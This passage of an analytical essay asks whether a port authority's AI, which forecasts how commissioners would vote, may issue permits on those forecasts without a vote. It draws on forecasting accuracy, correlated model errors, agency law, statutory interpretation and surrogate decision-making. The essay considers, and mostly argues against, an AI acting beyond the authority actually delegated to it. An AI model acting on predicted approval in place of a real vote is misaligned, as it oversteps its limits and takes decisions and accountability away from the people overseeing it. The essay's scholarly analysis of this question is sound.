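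On a small board, it matters a great deal whose vote the forecaster gets wrong. If a motion passes 3–2, a forecaster who mistakes one yes for a no will predict that it fails, while one who mistakes a no for a yes will still predict that it passes. So two forecasters could be equally accurate on individual votes even if one repeatedly misjudged the swing member.

### How new were the questions?

None of these studies tested a board's first vote on a subject its members had never discussed. They differ in how close they came to doing so and in what extra information their forecasters had.

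| Study | Was the question new to the voters? | Help that the port's AI would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | No, they set the same rate at every meeting | The previous rate and a long record of similar decisions |
| Hou and colleagues | No, they set the same rate at every meeting | Market odds on the decision |
| Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, in *DRAssist* | Partly, since each case differs | The other eight votes in the case |
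| Kreutner and colleagues | Often, but their parties had debated it | Party membership and speeches |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Only as a new mix of familiar features | Practice choices with the same features |
| Gudiño-Rosero | The pairings were, but the policies came from a public campaign | Other people's choices on the same policies |
| Shah and colleagues | Only as a new mix of five familiar features | Voters with fixed preferences |
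| Lequeu and colleagues | Yes for the participant, no for others | Other people's votes on the same proposal |

The European Parliament study comes closest to testing forecasts on matters a body has never voted on, because its proposals covered many subjects and the votes took place after the model's training data ended. It is also one of the studies where the forecasts improved least on a simple guess.

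A port could run a more relevant test on its own records. Staff would pick out the commission's first vote on each new subject, give the model only the papers that existed before the meeting, and compare its prediction with the result. They would also need to compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple rule, because on a commission that passes nine motions in ten, always predicting yes is right 90% of the time. Many boards publish their minutes online, so the model's training data may include the results of old votes. The port can avoid that problem by recording new forecasts before the commissioners vote.

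## How often would a forecast be wrong on new matters?

Suppose the port's forecaster predicts each commissioner's vote correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. That accuracy would be good compared with the studies so far. How often it predicts the majority correctly depends on how divided the commissioners are. If all five would vote yes, it can get two votes wrong and still predict the right outcome, so it is right about 97% of the time. If they would split 4–1, it is right about 91% of the time, and if they would split 3–2, about 71%.

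The forecaster can be right about a 3–2 vote in three ways. Say three commissioners would vote yes and two no:

- It gets all three yes votes right, so the other two don't matter: 0.85³ = 0.614.
- It gets two of the three right and mistakes at least one no for a yes: (3 × 0.85² × 0.15) × (1 − 0.85²) = 0.090.
- It gets one of the three right and mistakes both noes for yeses: (3 × 0.85 × 0.15²) × 0.15² = 0.001.

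The total is 0.706. About one in eight of these correct forecasts is right only because errors cancel out.

### Old votes and new matters

A forecaster's overall accuracy therefore depends on how many close votes it faces. The two mixes below are illustrative, not measured.

| True vote | Majority forecast correctly | Share of past votes | Share of new matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 97% | 70% | 20% |
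| 4–1 | 91% | 20% | 30% |
| 3–2 | 71% | 10% | 50% |

The forecast is wrong on about 7% of the past votes and 18% of the new matters, even though the forecaster predicts each commissioner equally well on both. Some matters go without a vote because nobody would disagree about them, and forecasts for a port with many of those would be wrong less than 18% of the time.

Accuracy on each commissioner would probably fall too. For *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a system built on a small language model to predict answers to the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The predicted share of people agreeing was within five percentage points of the real share 73.6% of the time for questions the survey had asked in other years, but only 17.5% of the time for questions missing from the training data altogether.

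The age of the answers mattered much less. Predictions still tracked the real results closely when the nearest data was at least eight years away. By analogy, one old vote on crewless ships might help a forecaster more than many recent votes on other subjects, at least if the same commissioners were still in office. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the missing questions, so current models may well narrow the gap. If accuracy on each commissioner fell to 75%, the port's forecaster would predict the majority's vote correctly on 72% of the new matters.

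Results from the US Supreme Court also suggest that adding up predicted votes may not make forecasts of outcomes much more accurate. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) correctly predicted 71.9% of justices' votes over nearly two centuries, but only 70.2% of case outcomes. If errors were independent, the majority of nine such predictions would be right in about 92% of unanimous cases, so either close votes or shared errors offset the gain from combining votes. An earlier version, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014), reported a similar gap and attributed it partly to the model's success with justices far from the court's ideological centre, who are less likely to decide a close case.

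### Learning only from matters that reached a vote

The Supreme Court receives thousands of petitions a year but, as Katz and colleagues note, has recently issued only 70 to 90 opinions a term. A model trained on those opinions has no examples of how the justices would have decided the other cases. A port's minutes have the same gap, because they record votes only on matters that someone chose to bring forward, often a chair who expected to win.

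Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so nobody could check an AI's judgment on applicants it would have accepted but the officers had refused. Without further assumptions, the data can only give a range for how well the AI would have done alone.

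This research concerns bail, loans and medicine, but its reasoning also applies to votes. Suppose the forecaster was right about 279 of 300 recorded votes, or 93%, and another 100 matters never came to a vote. From the record alone, its accuracy on those 100 matters could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its accuracy across all 400 could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

Narrowing that range takes assumptions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error in a new setting by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and to kinds of case whose outcomes rarely entered the record. On hospital data, this tracked the true error better than correcting for only one of the two problems. Their method relies on four conditions:

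1. Among cases with the same recorded features, having a recorded outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is.
2. The same features lead to the same outcomes, on average, in the old and new settings.
3. Every kind of case had some chance of getting a recorded outcome.
4. The new cases are not too unlike the old ones.

Conditions 1 and 2 cannot be tested directly with the data. At a port, condition 1 would probably fail whenever a chair held back a motion because two colleagues had privately expressed doubts. Condition 4 fails for the crewless ship because, however the permits for crewed ships are weighted, none of them is an example without a crew.

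A commissioner may also have no view yet for a forecast to recover. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes an outcome that exists but is hidden from one that exists only once someone makes the decision. A commissioner's view of crewless ships, for example, may not form until the meeting.

### Errors that point the same way

The port's forecaster is a single model that predicts all five commissioners' votes from one application. If it overlooks the fuel barge, it will probably misjudge every commissioner who cares about fire. Correlated errors like these don't always reduce accuracy. In the extreme case, where the model gets all five votes right or all five wrong, accuracy drops from 97% to 85% on unanimous matters but rises from 71% to 85% on 3–2 votes.

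A bias towards yes is a bigger worry, and Kreutner and colleagues found one in their main model when they tested it without a persona. Suppose the forecaster predicts yes votes correctly 95% of the time and no votes 75% of the time. It will correctly predict the outcome of about 92% of motions that pass 3–2, but only 46% of those that fail 3–2. Its average accuracy per vote across both kinds of motion is still 85%, so reporting only that average would hide the problem. An AI acting on these forecasts would issue many permits that the commissioners would have refused.

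Checking a forecast by asking several models helps less than it seems to. The argument for doing so comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more reliable than a single voter. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can erode or even reverse this advantage.

Kohli (2026) measured this effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority answer matched that of 100 people 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had erred independently. In general, *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for nine models with a correlation of 0.39. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated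 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

Disagreement between models reveals some mistakes, but not the errors they all share. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six models estimated how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions, and 58% of the variation in error was common to all six. Zerhoudi then simulated sending humans the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, the share with unacceptably large errors fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

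Correcting for a known bias worked better, provided the bias was measured on the same question. Subtracting the models' bias in seven countries from their forecasts for the other five cut the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Using the bias from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points. For a port, this suggests that other ports' votes on crewless ships would be more useful for correcting a forecast than its own votes on dredging.

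The interest-rate simulation has a similar problem. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that its forecasts averaged 7.6 basis points too high in 2015–2019 and 15.8 too low in 2022–2023. A correction learned in the earlier period would have lowered the later forecasts and made them worse.

### New members

The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR)* go back to 1997, but they hold less data on the current members than that suggests, because members leave. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) for an annual report to Congress lists Wright as chairman, with Caputo, Hanson, Crowell and Marzano. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) for the next report, less than a year later, lists Nieh and Weaver instead of Caputo and Hanson, with Nieh as chairman and Wright still a member.

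Suppose the port also gains two new commissioners, and the forecaster predicts their votes correctly only 60% of the time. Its accuracy falls from 97% to 91% on unanimous matters and from 71% to about 61% on 3–2 votes. The 61% figure is an average over which side of the vote each new commissioner is on.

### Checking a forecast when no vote follows

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Checking this for an AI that forecasts commissioners' votes requires actual votes, and some of those never happen if the AI acts on its forecasts. If it acts whenever it is confident and asks the commissioners only when it is unsure, they will never vote on the matters where it was confident but wrong.

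*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in systems that predict which actions are worth trying. An action with a low score may never run, so nothing corrects the score. The remedy is to give every candidate a minimum chance of being tried. Acting on predictions can also change later cases, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. For example, shipowners might copy the wording of successful applications.

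The port could pick one in twenty of its confident forecasts at random and put them to a vote before acting. With 100 such forecasts a year, that would produce five votes. Distinguishing an accuracy of 82% from one of 93% would take roughly 50 votes, or ten years, and many of the commissioners would have left by then. Votes to ratify the AI's acts are a poor substitute because they come after the ship has arrived.

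Some checks can find errors in a forecast without any voting record. If a forecaster gives a motion a 70% chance of passing and, asked separately, a 50% chance of failing, at least one of the numbers is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses contradictions of this kind to find errors where nobody knows the right answer. Small mismatches can be noise, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a statistical test that allows for them. Passing these checks doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, since a model's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about what a commissioner wants.

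### Acting or waiting

The choice between acting on a forecast and waiting for a vote resembles the earlier one about referring questions that may be new. Acting is better only if (1 − *p*) × *H* is smaller than *D*, where *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, *H* is the harm from a wrong act and *D* is the harm from delay.

With *p* = 0.82, *H* = 100 and *D* = 5, the expected harm of acting is 0.18 × 100 = 18. This is greater than *D*, so the AI should wait. Acting would be better than waiting only if *p* were above 95%, and even the 93% accuracy on past votes is below that.

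The AI can do better than use one average for every matter, because the predicted margin is informative. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. A similar calculation for the port, using the mix of new matters above and assuming that the true majority is equally likely to be for or against, gives these results:

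| Predicted vote | Share of forecasts | Majority forecast correctly | Expected harm of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 12% | 99% | 1 |
| 4–1 | 33% | 93% | 7 |
| 3–2 | 55% | 72% | 28 |

Acting would be worthwhile only when the forecaster predicts a unanimous vote, which happens on about one matter in eight, and only if errors are independent. When all nine models on Kohli's panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. At that rate the expected harm would be 9, and the AI should wait in these cases too.

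The rule treats *p* as known, although the port would have little data for estimating it on new matters. It also puts harms to different people on one scale. In D'Amour's loan example, a wrongly approved loan mainly hurts the lender, and a wrongly refused one hurts the applicant. At the port, delay mostly hurts the shipowner, while a fire would endanger the neighbours. Weighing these harms against each other is itself a policy question for the commissioners.

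*H* should also include every later permit that repeats the mistake. Waiting can also produce a better decision, as it did with Wednesday's change of berth. The rule compares only harms, so it does not settle whether the AI may act without a vote, even when the forecast is certain to be right.

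## Does a correct forecast give authority to act?

Suppose the port's AI forecaster is never wrong. On Monday it predicts that the commissioners will admit the crewless ship by three votes to one, at a different berth and with a tug alongside, and on Wednesday they do exactly that. If the AI had issued the same permit on Monday, the owner would have had an answer two days sooner and the commissioners would have saved a morning. But the permit would still have needed someone's authority.

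### What an agent may infer

Agency law offers the most practical argument for acting on the forecast, because agents don't have to wait for explicit instructions. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces section 2.02 of the Restatement, which gives an agent actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct imply. The section also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf without asking.

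In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare this implied authority with the problem of software that works from incomplete instructions. An agent told to send a document overnight can choose the courier if the principal didn't name one. If the principal set a $100 limit and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the difference. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent, partly because the law disciplines human agents with penalties that software cannot suffer.

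A defender of forecasting could say that an AI with twenty years of minutes has better evidence of the commission's objectives than any clerk. If the AI's understanding of those objectives is reasonable and correct, it seems to pass the test in section 2.02.

Under section 3.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal creates actual authority through words or conduct that the agent reasonably understands as agreement to the act. Believing that the principal would agree is different from believing that it has agreed. For example, someone who knows for certain that a neighbour will buy a particular car on Saturday has no authority to sign for it in the neighbour's name on Friday.

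One of Open Casebook's exercises shows how narrow implied authority can be. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, an old enemy of Paul's, adds a clause sending Paul's claims over childhood bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign, because a reasonable person wouldn't take an instruction to buy books as permission to give up a trial on an unrelated matter. Presumably the answer would be the same even if Paul liked arbitration.

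A forecast can still help an agent interpret what the principal has said. The port's AI might use one to judge whether the commissioners, when they delegated berthing agreements, regarded the space for a master's name as a condition or just a line on a form. But the AI would then be interpreting a vote they had already cast, and it may find that the vote didn't deal with crewless ships at all.

Under agency law, a prediction of the principal's wishes can suspend an agent's authority, even though it cannot create that authority. Section 3.09 says an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Suppose the commission had delegated decisions on permits for small crewless ships to the AI, and one of these ships then burned at another port. If the forecaster now predicted four votes against such permits, the AI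 should hold the next permit and ask the commission, even though nobody had withdrawn the delegation.

### Speaking for an absent lawmaker

An older argument for forecasting comes from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are written in general terms, and sooner or later a case arises that the wording doesn't fit. Aristotle says it is then right to correct the omission and "say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He doesn't blame the law or the lawmaker for the gap, because practical affairs are too varied for any general statement to cover them all.

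This lets an interpreter reconstruct a decision, but only to correct an existing law. Aristotle adds in the same chapter that no law can settle some matters in advance, and that these need a decree. His word for decree, *psephisma*, usually meant a measure that an assembly passed by vote. He compares such a decree to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of each stone.

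On Aristotle's account, the crewless ship could be either an awkward case under the berthing rules or a new subject that they don't cover. If it is an awkward case, the AI might work out what the commissioners would have written had they thought of it. If it is a new subject, it needs a decree. Aristotle's lawmaker is also absent, but the AI can phone the port's commissioners.

### Estimating preferences, or prompting an answer

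Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, gives prediction a larger role. Elhauge argues that when every method of interpretation has failed to settle what a statute means, courts should minimise the expected dissatisfaction of "enactable preferences" rather than rely on their own views of good policy, as many scholars assume they must. Enactable preferences are those that could get through the legislature, which rules out a policy that one party favours and another can block. Elhauge compares this approach to contract law, where courts fill gaps with terms the parties would have wanted.

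Elhauge's rule of minimising dissatisfaction sometimes means choosing an outcome that is unlikely to be the legislature's favourite. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that the port commission would grant a permit outright, 15% that it would attach conditions and 40% that it would refuse. Suppose also that the commission's dissatisfaction is 0 if the AI does what it wanted, 3 if the AI is one step away, and 10 if the AI grants when it wanted to refuse, or the reverse. The expected dissatisfaction is 4.45 for granting, 4.95 for refusing and 2.55 for attaching conditions. An AI following the rule would attach conditions, although that is the least likely result of a vote.

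Elhauge says a judge can't use the method to depart from a clear statute just because today's legislature would probably change it, since that would bypass the procedure for changing statutes. Evidence that preferences have changed must come from official action, not polls, partly because judges might otherwise pass off their own preferences as the legislature's. The method also applies only where an enacted statute was meant to cover the matter but left it unclear. If the commission has never voted on a matter, there may be no enactment to clarify. A court also has to rule on the case before it, whereas the port's AI can refer the request to the commission.

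In a companion article, Elhauge argues that courts should sometimes choose a reading because it will prompt the legislature to legislate. Suppose reading A has a 60% chance of matching what the legislature wants, and reading B has a 40% chance. The legislature would never correct A, even if it were wrong, but would always correct B if it were wrong. Choosing A would then satisfy the legislature 60% of the time, while choosing B would eventually satisfy it every time.

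B can be the better choice even when correction is much less certain than in this deliberately extreme example. If the legislature would correct a wrong B with probability *r*, and would still never correct a wrong A, B ends in the right result with probability 0.4 + 0.6*r*. This exceeds A's 0.6 whenever *r* is above one third. Elhauge adds that the legislature's preferences must be unclear and the harm from a wrong result in the meantime must be acceptable.

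How likely a wrong result is to be corrected depends on whom it burdens. Elhauge uses this to explain why courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Prosecutors can get a legislature's attention more easily than people accused of crimes can, so a reading that burdens prosecutors is more likely to lead to a clear statute.

At the port, the same reasoning favours holding the permit until the commission votes. A shipowner who hears that a vote is required has good reason to ask for one, but people who live near the fuel barge may never learn about a permit that software issued in seconds.

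But this argument for asking doesn't apply if the forecaster is perfect. Elhauge accepts that a court has no reason to provoke the legislature into stating its wishes if the court is already certain of them. Anyone who thinks the AI should still wait needs an argument that doesn't rely on the risk of error.

### Agreement that never happened

In *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. He was responding to Rawls, who had asked which principles people would agree on if none of them knew their own place in society. Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday the owner learns what it is worth. It would be unfair to force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even though it is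 true that the owner would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin allowed that the reasons someone would have had for agreeing to a result may also be reasons to think it fair. But then those reasons support the result, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. A shore crew and a tug with fire pumps are good reasons to admit the ship, whether or not anyone ran the forecaster, and they belong in the papers for Wednesday's meeting.

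Dworkin was discussing whether to hold people to bargains they never made, but his argument also applies when an AI does its principal a favour, because the favour can affect other people. Three commissioners might well be grateful for the permit. It also affects the fourth commissioner, who thinks the ship is dangerous, and the people who live by the harbour. Their best reason to accept the result is that the commission voted and their side lost, and they don't have that reason if nobody voted.

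### Matters left undecided

Frank Easterbrook, who later became a federal appeals judge, made a related argument about legislatures in *Statutes' Domains* (1983). He wrote that a statute covers only what its makers expected and expressly resolved, unless it plainly gives courts the power to develop the law further. On any other matter, in his view, a court must hold the statute inapplicable and look to other sources of law. *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives* describes the article as widely regarded as a foundation of textualism, the school that puts a law's text before its makers' aims.

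One of Easterbrook's reasons was that the limited length of a legislature's term is a check on its power, and a judge who keeps deciding matters on its behalf removes that check. People often draw the opposite conclusion from legislators' limited time, saying that judges must fill gaps because legislators are too busy to foresee everything.

Easterbrook (2010), in *Judges as Honest Agents*, argues that a poll of legislators isn't law, even if a judge is sure that it shows what they favour, because it hasn't gone through the procedure for making law. This argument relies on the US Constitution, which requires both houses of Congress to pass the same text and gives the president a veto. A port commission has no second house, but if its rules and the open-meetings law require three yes votes at a public meeting, a prediction of three yes votes doesn't meet that requirement, for much the same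 reason.

Easterbrook's example is *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991). A hospital had won a civil rights suit over Medicaid payments and wanted the loser to pay for its expert witnesses as well as its lawyers. The statute mentioned only lawyers' fees. The hospital argued that Congress would have included experts if it had thought about them, and later statutes did include them. The Supreme Court refused, saying its role was not "to forecast what the law, as amended, will be".

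Eight months after *Casey*, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which let courts award experts' fees in some civil rights cases. The new provision applied to job discrimination and certain other claims, but not to claims under the section the hospital had used. A court that correctly predicted that Congress would change the law, and awarded the fees for that reason, would still have given the hospital something that Congress did not.

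The 1991 Act also illustrates Easterbrook's point that legislation comes in packages. It reversed several court decisions that had favoured employers, but it also capped damages and changed some decisions that had favoured workers. In Easterbrook's view, the parts that helped workers could not have passed without the parts that helped employers. Port commissioners can make similar bargains, such as supporting the crewless ship in return for a colleague's vote on dredging. A perfect forecaster would predict that the commission will admit the ship, but an AI that issued the permit straight away would give one side what it bargained for before the other side got anything.

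Richard Posner, another judge, had compared an unclear statute to a muddled instruction. A secretary is told to cancel lunch with one person, but the calendar shows lunch with another, so the secretary has to guess what the boss wants. Easterbrook replied that such examples assume one living principal with one aim. Statutes have many authors whose aims conflict, so a judge who improves on the text favours some of them over the rest.

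A port commission is in office and can answer a question, as a secretary's boss can, but its members want different things, as members of Congress do. An AI that guesses what the commission would decide therefore has less excuse than a judge interpreting an old statute, because the AI can ask. It also takes sides among the members more than a secretary would by guessing what one boss wants.

### What a vote adds

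Many of the benefits of a vote come from the meeting, where members hear one another, learn facts and change their minds. On Wednesday the discussion led to a new berth. A perfect forecaster would have predicted all of this, including the amendment, so these benefits give us more reason to distrust real forecasters than to reject a perfect one.

Other benefits exist only if the vote takes place. A commissioner who votes no can explain why on the record, and a later commission, a court or a newspaper can use that explanation. Residents can attend and object before the decision. If the tug fails and the barge burns, voters can ask the three commissioners who voted yes to defend their votes. If the permit had been issued on a forecast instead, each of the three could truthfully say they had never voted for it.

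Company law reflects the difference between having a preference and casting a vote. American shareholders can appoint a proxy to vote for them, but directors generally cannot. Shareholders may vote in their own interest, while directors owe the company their own judgment after discussion with colleagues. Acting on a forecast of the majority's vote departs further from this duty than using a proxy would, because the director hasn't appointed the person or program that supplies the vote.

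Legislatures sometimes allow proxy voting, but on strict terms. Between May 2020 and January 2023, the US House of Representatives let an absent member vote through a colleague. The colleague had to follow the member's exact instructions and couldn't vote on a guess, even if they knew the member's views well.

This matters less for small decisions. Boards delegate questions such as whether a ship may stay an extra night because nobody needs a recorded dissent on them. An actual vote is more valuable when a decision commits the body to more or when more people have a stake in it.

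### Patients who cannot be asked

Medicine is where people most often act on someone else's hypothetical choice. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them than when the law had assigned them, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve their accuracy.

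Hospitals follow surrogates' decisions even though surrogates are wrong about what the patient would want a third of the time. Their authority comes from the patient's appointment or from a law that ranks relatives, not from their accuracy. A friend who guessed right 95% of the time would have no such authority without an appointment or a place in the ranking. Once surrogates have authority, they owe it to the patient to be accurate.

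The low accuracy led some researchers to propose a patient preference predictor. Rid and Wendler (2014) described a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's choice from facts such as age, sex and religion, using surveys of what similar people want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model further on the patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts and medical records. They argued for building such a model but did not report testing one.

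Critics have raised objections that apply even to accurate predictions. Sharadin (2018) compared using statistics to predict patients' wishes to a problem in the law of evidence, where many people think a court shouldn't find a bus company liable just because it owns most of the buses in town. Similarly, treating a patient according to what similar people want may fail to treat the patient as an individual. Basing the prediction on the patient's own data weakens this objection. For a port, this is a reason to rely more on a commissioner's own votes and remarks than on party membership.

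Mainz (2023) raised a different objection, that some patients may not want an algorithm to determine their treatment, even if it would choose correctly. A commissioner could likewise favour the crewless ship and still object to software admitting it. The AI could also try to predict whether the commission would vote to let it act on forecasts. But a predicted permission, like a predicted permit, is one the commission hasn't granted, and adding a third forecast to support the second wouldn't change that.

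Defenders of preference predictors have a strong reply, because somebody must decide for the patient and the alternatives are often worse. Doctors can't wait for an unconscious patient's opinion, and a predictor can at least help a surrogate who is guessing. The reply is much weaker when the person whose wishes matter can be asked, and a port commission can usually answer within days.

Courts have made a similar distinction for agents in emergencies. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a shipment of tomatoes at Weymouth. The tomatoes were starting to rot, so the railway company sold them locally without consulting their owner. An English appeal court held the company liable because it could have contacted the owner first, even though the owner may have wanted it to sell.

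The 1958 edition of the Restatement took much the same approach. If an unforeseen situation arose and an agent could not in practice reach the principal, the agent could do what seemed necessary to save the principal from a substantial loss. This reasoning would support moving a moored ship without a vote if it caught fire at 3 a.m., but not admitting the crewless ship on Monday, when the commissioners were reachable and most of the loss from delay would have fallen on the shipowner.

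A board without a quorum is closer to the unconscious patient, but the comparison fails when most of the board's seats are empty. The patient had views before falling ill, and a surrogate can try to apply them. A commission with four of its six seats empty has only two members whose views anyone can study. To predict how a majority would vote, the forecaster would have to guess who will fill the other seats.

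### A vote to be bound by forecasts

The strongest middle position is that a forecast gives no authority, so the body must grant it. The port commission could vote, in public and in advance, to let the executive director issue certain permits whenever the forecaster predicts enough support. The authority would then come from that vote, as in any standing delegation. This would answer Dworkin's objection, because the agreement would be real, and most of Easterbrook's, because the commission would have followed its own procedure.

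In a short story in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) imagined something similar for citizens. Everyone has a "voting avatar", a program that learns a person's opinions and votes for them under the supervision of a central authority. One citizen, Sylvia, gets the day's political agenda each morning and usually ignores it. One day her avatar suggests voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, because of some dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. She finds that talking it over with the avatar for five minutes helps her work out what she thinks. Grandi left the legal status of such votes open.

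Sylvia's avatar votes only for her. It would be different if a port commission passed a forecasting rule 3–2 and the software then recorded predicted votes for all five commissioners, including the two who opposed the rule. A majority can normally delegate the commission's work, but that doesn't give it the right to cast a colleague's vote. The rule should therefore treat the forecast as a condition for the director's decision, like a limit on the ship's length, and the minutes should not record the predictions as votes.

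Such a delegation would need more detail than an ordinary one:

| What the commission must settle | A possible answer at the port |
|---|---|
| The matters covered | Stays of up to three days by crewless ships under 100 metres, with no dangerous cargo |
| The question to forecast | Whether the current commissioners, after reading the harbour master's report, would approve this permit as drafted |
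| The result required | At least four predicted yes votes |
| The forecaster | One named version, tested on the commission's past first votes |
| The chance to object | 24 hours' notice, during which any commissioner can send the permit to a meeting |
| The responsible person | The executive director, who signs and gives reasons |
| The end date | One year, or earlier if the commission's membership changes |

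Before they vote, the commissioners should also know how often the forecaster is wrong. When a principal consents in advance to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, section 8.06 of the Restatement requires the agent to disclose the important facts. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The rule was written for conflicts of interest, but it is a sensible minimum here. Under it, a vote covering "any matter the commission has not considered" would be too broad, since the commissioners couldn't know what they were agreeing to.

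But if the commissioners can describe the ships they would accept, they could write those conditions into a rule. Shipowners could read the rule and plan around it, and a court could check whether the port had followed it. A condition based on a forecast is hard for an owner to plan around, because it depends on a model's estimate of five people's opinions.

Forecasts would be more useful as an extra check on an ordinary rule. A permit would have to meet the commission's written conditions, and the director would send it to the commission if the forecaster predicted that even one commissioner would object. The commission would lose some time if the forecaster wrongly predicted an objection, but any permit approved because the forecaster missed one would still meet the commission's conditions.

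### Would the law allow it?

Courts do not seem to have ruled on a delegation of this kind, so the answer has to come from related rules. Some statutes settle the question for certain decisions by reserving them to the members, such as the FEC's rules and the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Under section 3.04 of the Restatement, if a principal can't delegate an act, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's, and even an accurate forecast wouldn't change that.

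A forecast is also a poor basis for decisions that require a hearing. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City challenged maximum rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture, alleging that he had neither heard nor read their evidence and arguments. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though assistants could collect and analyse the evidence. If a shipowner has a right to a hearing before the commissioners, simulating how they would have responded is unlikely to satisfy that right.

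A forecast of the commissioners' votes also doesn't supply reasons for the decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges a federal agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. A prediction that three commissioners would have agreed doesn't show whether a ship can safely berth near a fuel barge. State law may require less of a port, but the director would still be wise to base each permit on facts about the ship and use the forecast only to decide whether to refer the application to the commission.

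Buying the forecaster from a software company also raises the question of who holds the power. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent can appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. The court in *United States Telecom Association* held that federal officials normally need Congress's permission to delegate decisions outside their agency. Delegating to the director, with the model as a tool, is safer than delegating to the model or its maker. The legal case is strongest for routine permits that the port can cancel, and weakest for general rules, penalties and licences that need a hearing.

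### The FCC's matching vote

The FCC's August 2026 vote is close to a real example of a correct forecast. Five months after the Media Bureau waived the ownership cap for Nexstar, the commission voted 2–1 to repeal it. Suppose the bureau had used a forecaster in March that correctly predicted the result and each commissioner's vote.

A correct prediction of the commission's decision doesn't give the bureau authority to grant the waiver. The FCC's novelty rule requires the bureau to refer new questions that existing precedents and guidelines can't resolve, and a prediction is neither a precedent nor a guideline. Treating it as one would let staff bypass the rule whenever they knew the commissioners' views, as staff who work for the chair of a three-member commission often will.

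Elhauge's approach helps the bureau more, because Elhauge accepts official action as evidence of what a body wants. The commission's votes in 2013, 2016 and 2017 were official action, so the bureau could use them to interpret an unclear rule. The bureau could use the August vote the same way only after that vote took place. A forecast of it in March would have been the kind of evidence Elhauge excludes.

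When the commissioners voted in August to repeal the cap, they left it in force until January 11, 2027. It is hard to see how predicting that vote in March could have given the bureau more power than the vote itself gave anyone. The prediction would also have been about repealing the cap for every company, and two commissioners who supported that might still have wanted conditions on a waiver for one.

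Skipping the vote caused problems that would have arisen even if everyone had correctly predicted on March 19 how the commissioners would vote. Gomez could issue a statement in March, but she could not vote against the waiver, and the other two commissioners didn't have to defend it with their own votes. Nexstar's opponents had no decision by the full commission to challenge, so the D.C. Circuit dismissed their appeals as premature.

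Under the middle position, the commission could have voted before March to let the bureau waive the cap, within stated limits, when the bureau expected a majority to agree. Gomez could have opposed that delegation, and opponents could have challenged it. The commission held no such vote, and whether it can now approve the waiver is a question of ratification. If Gomez is right that Congress set the cap, a forecast of the commission's vote would have been irrelevant.

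## Who controls the forecast, and could that control capture the body?

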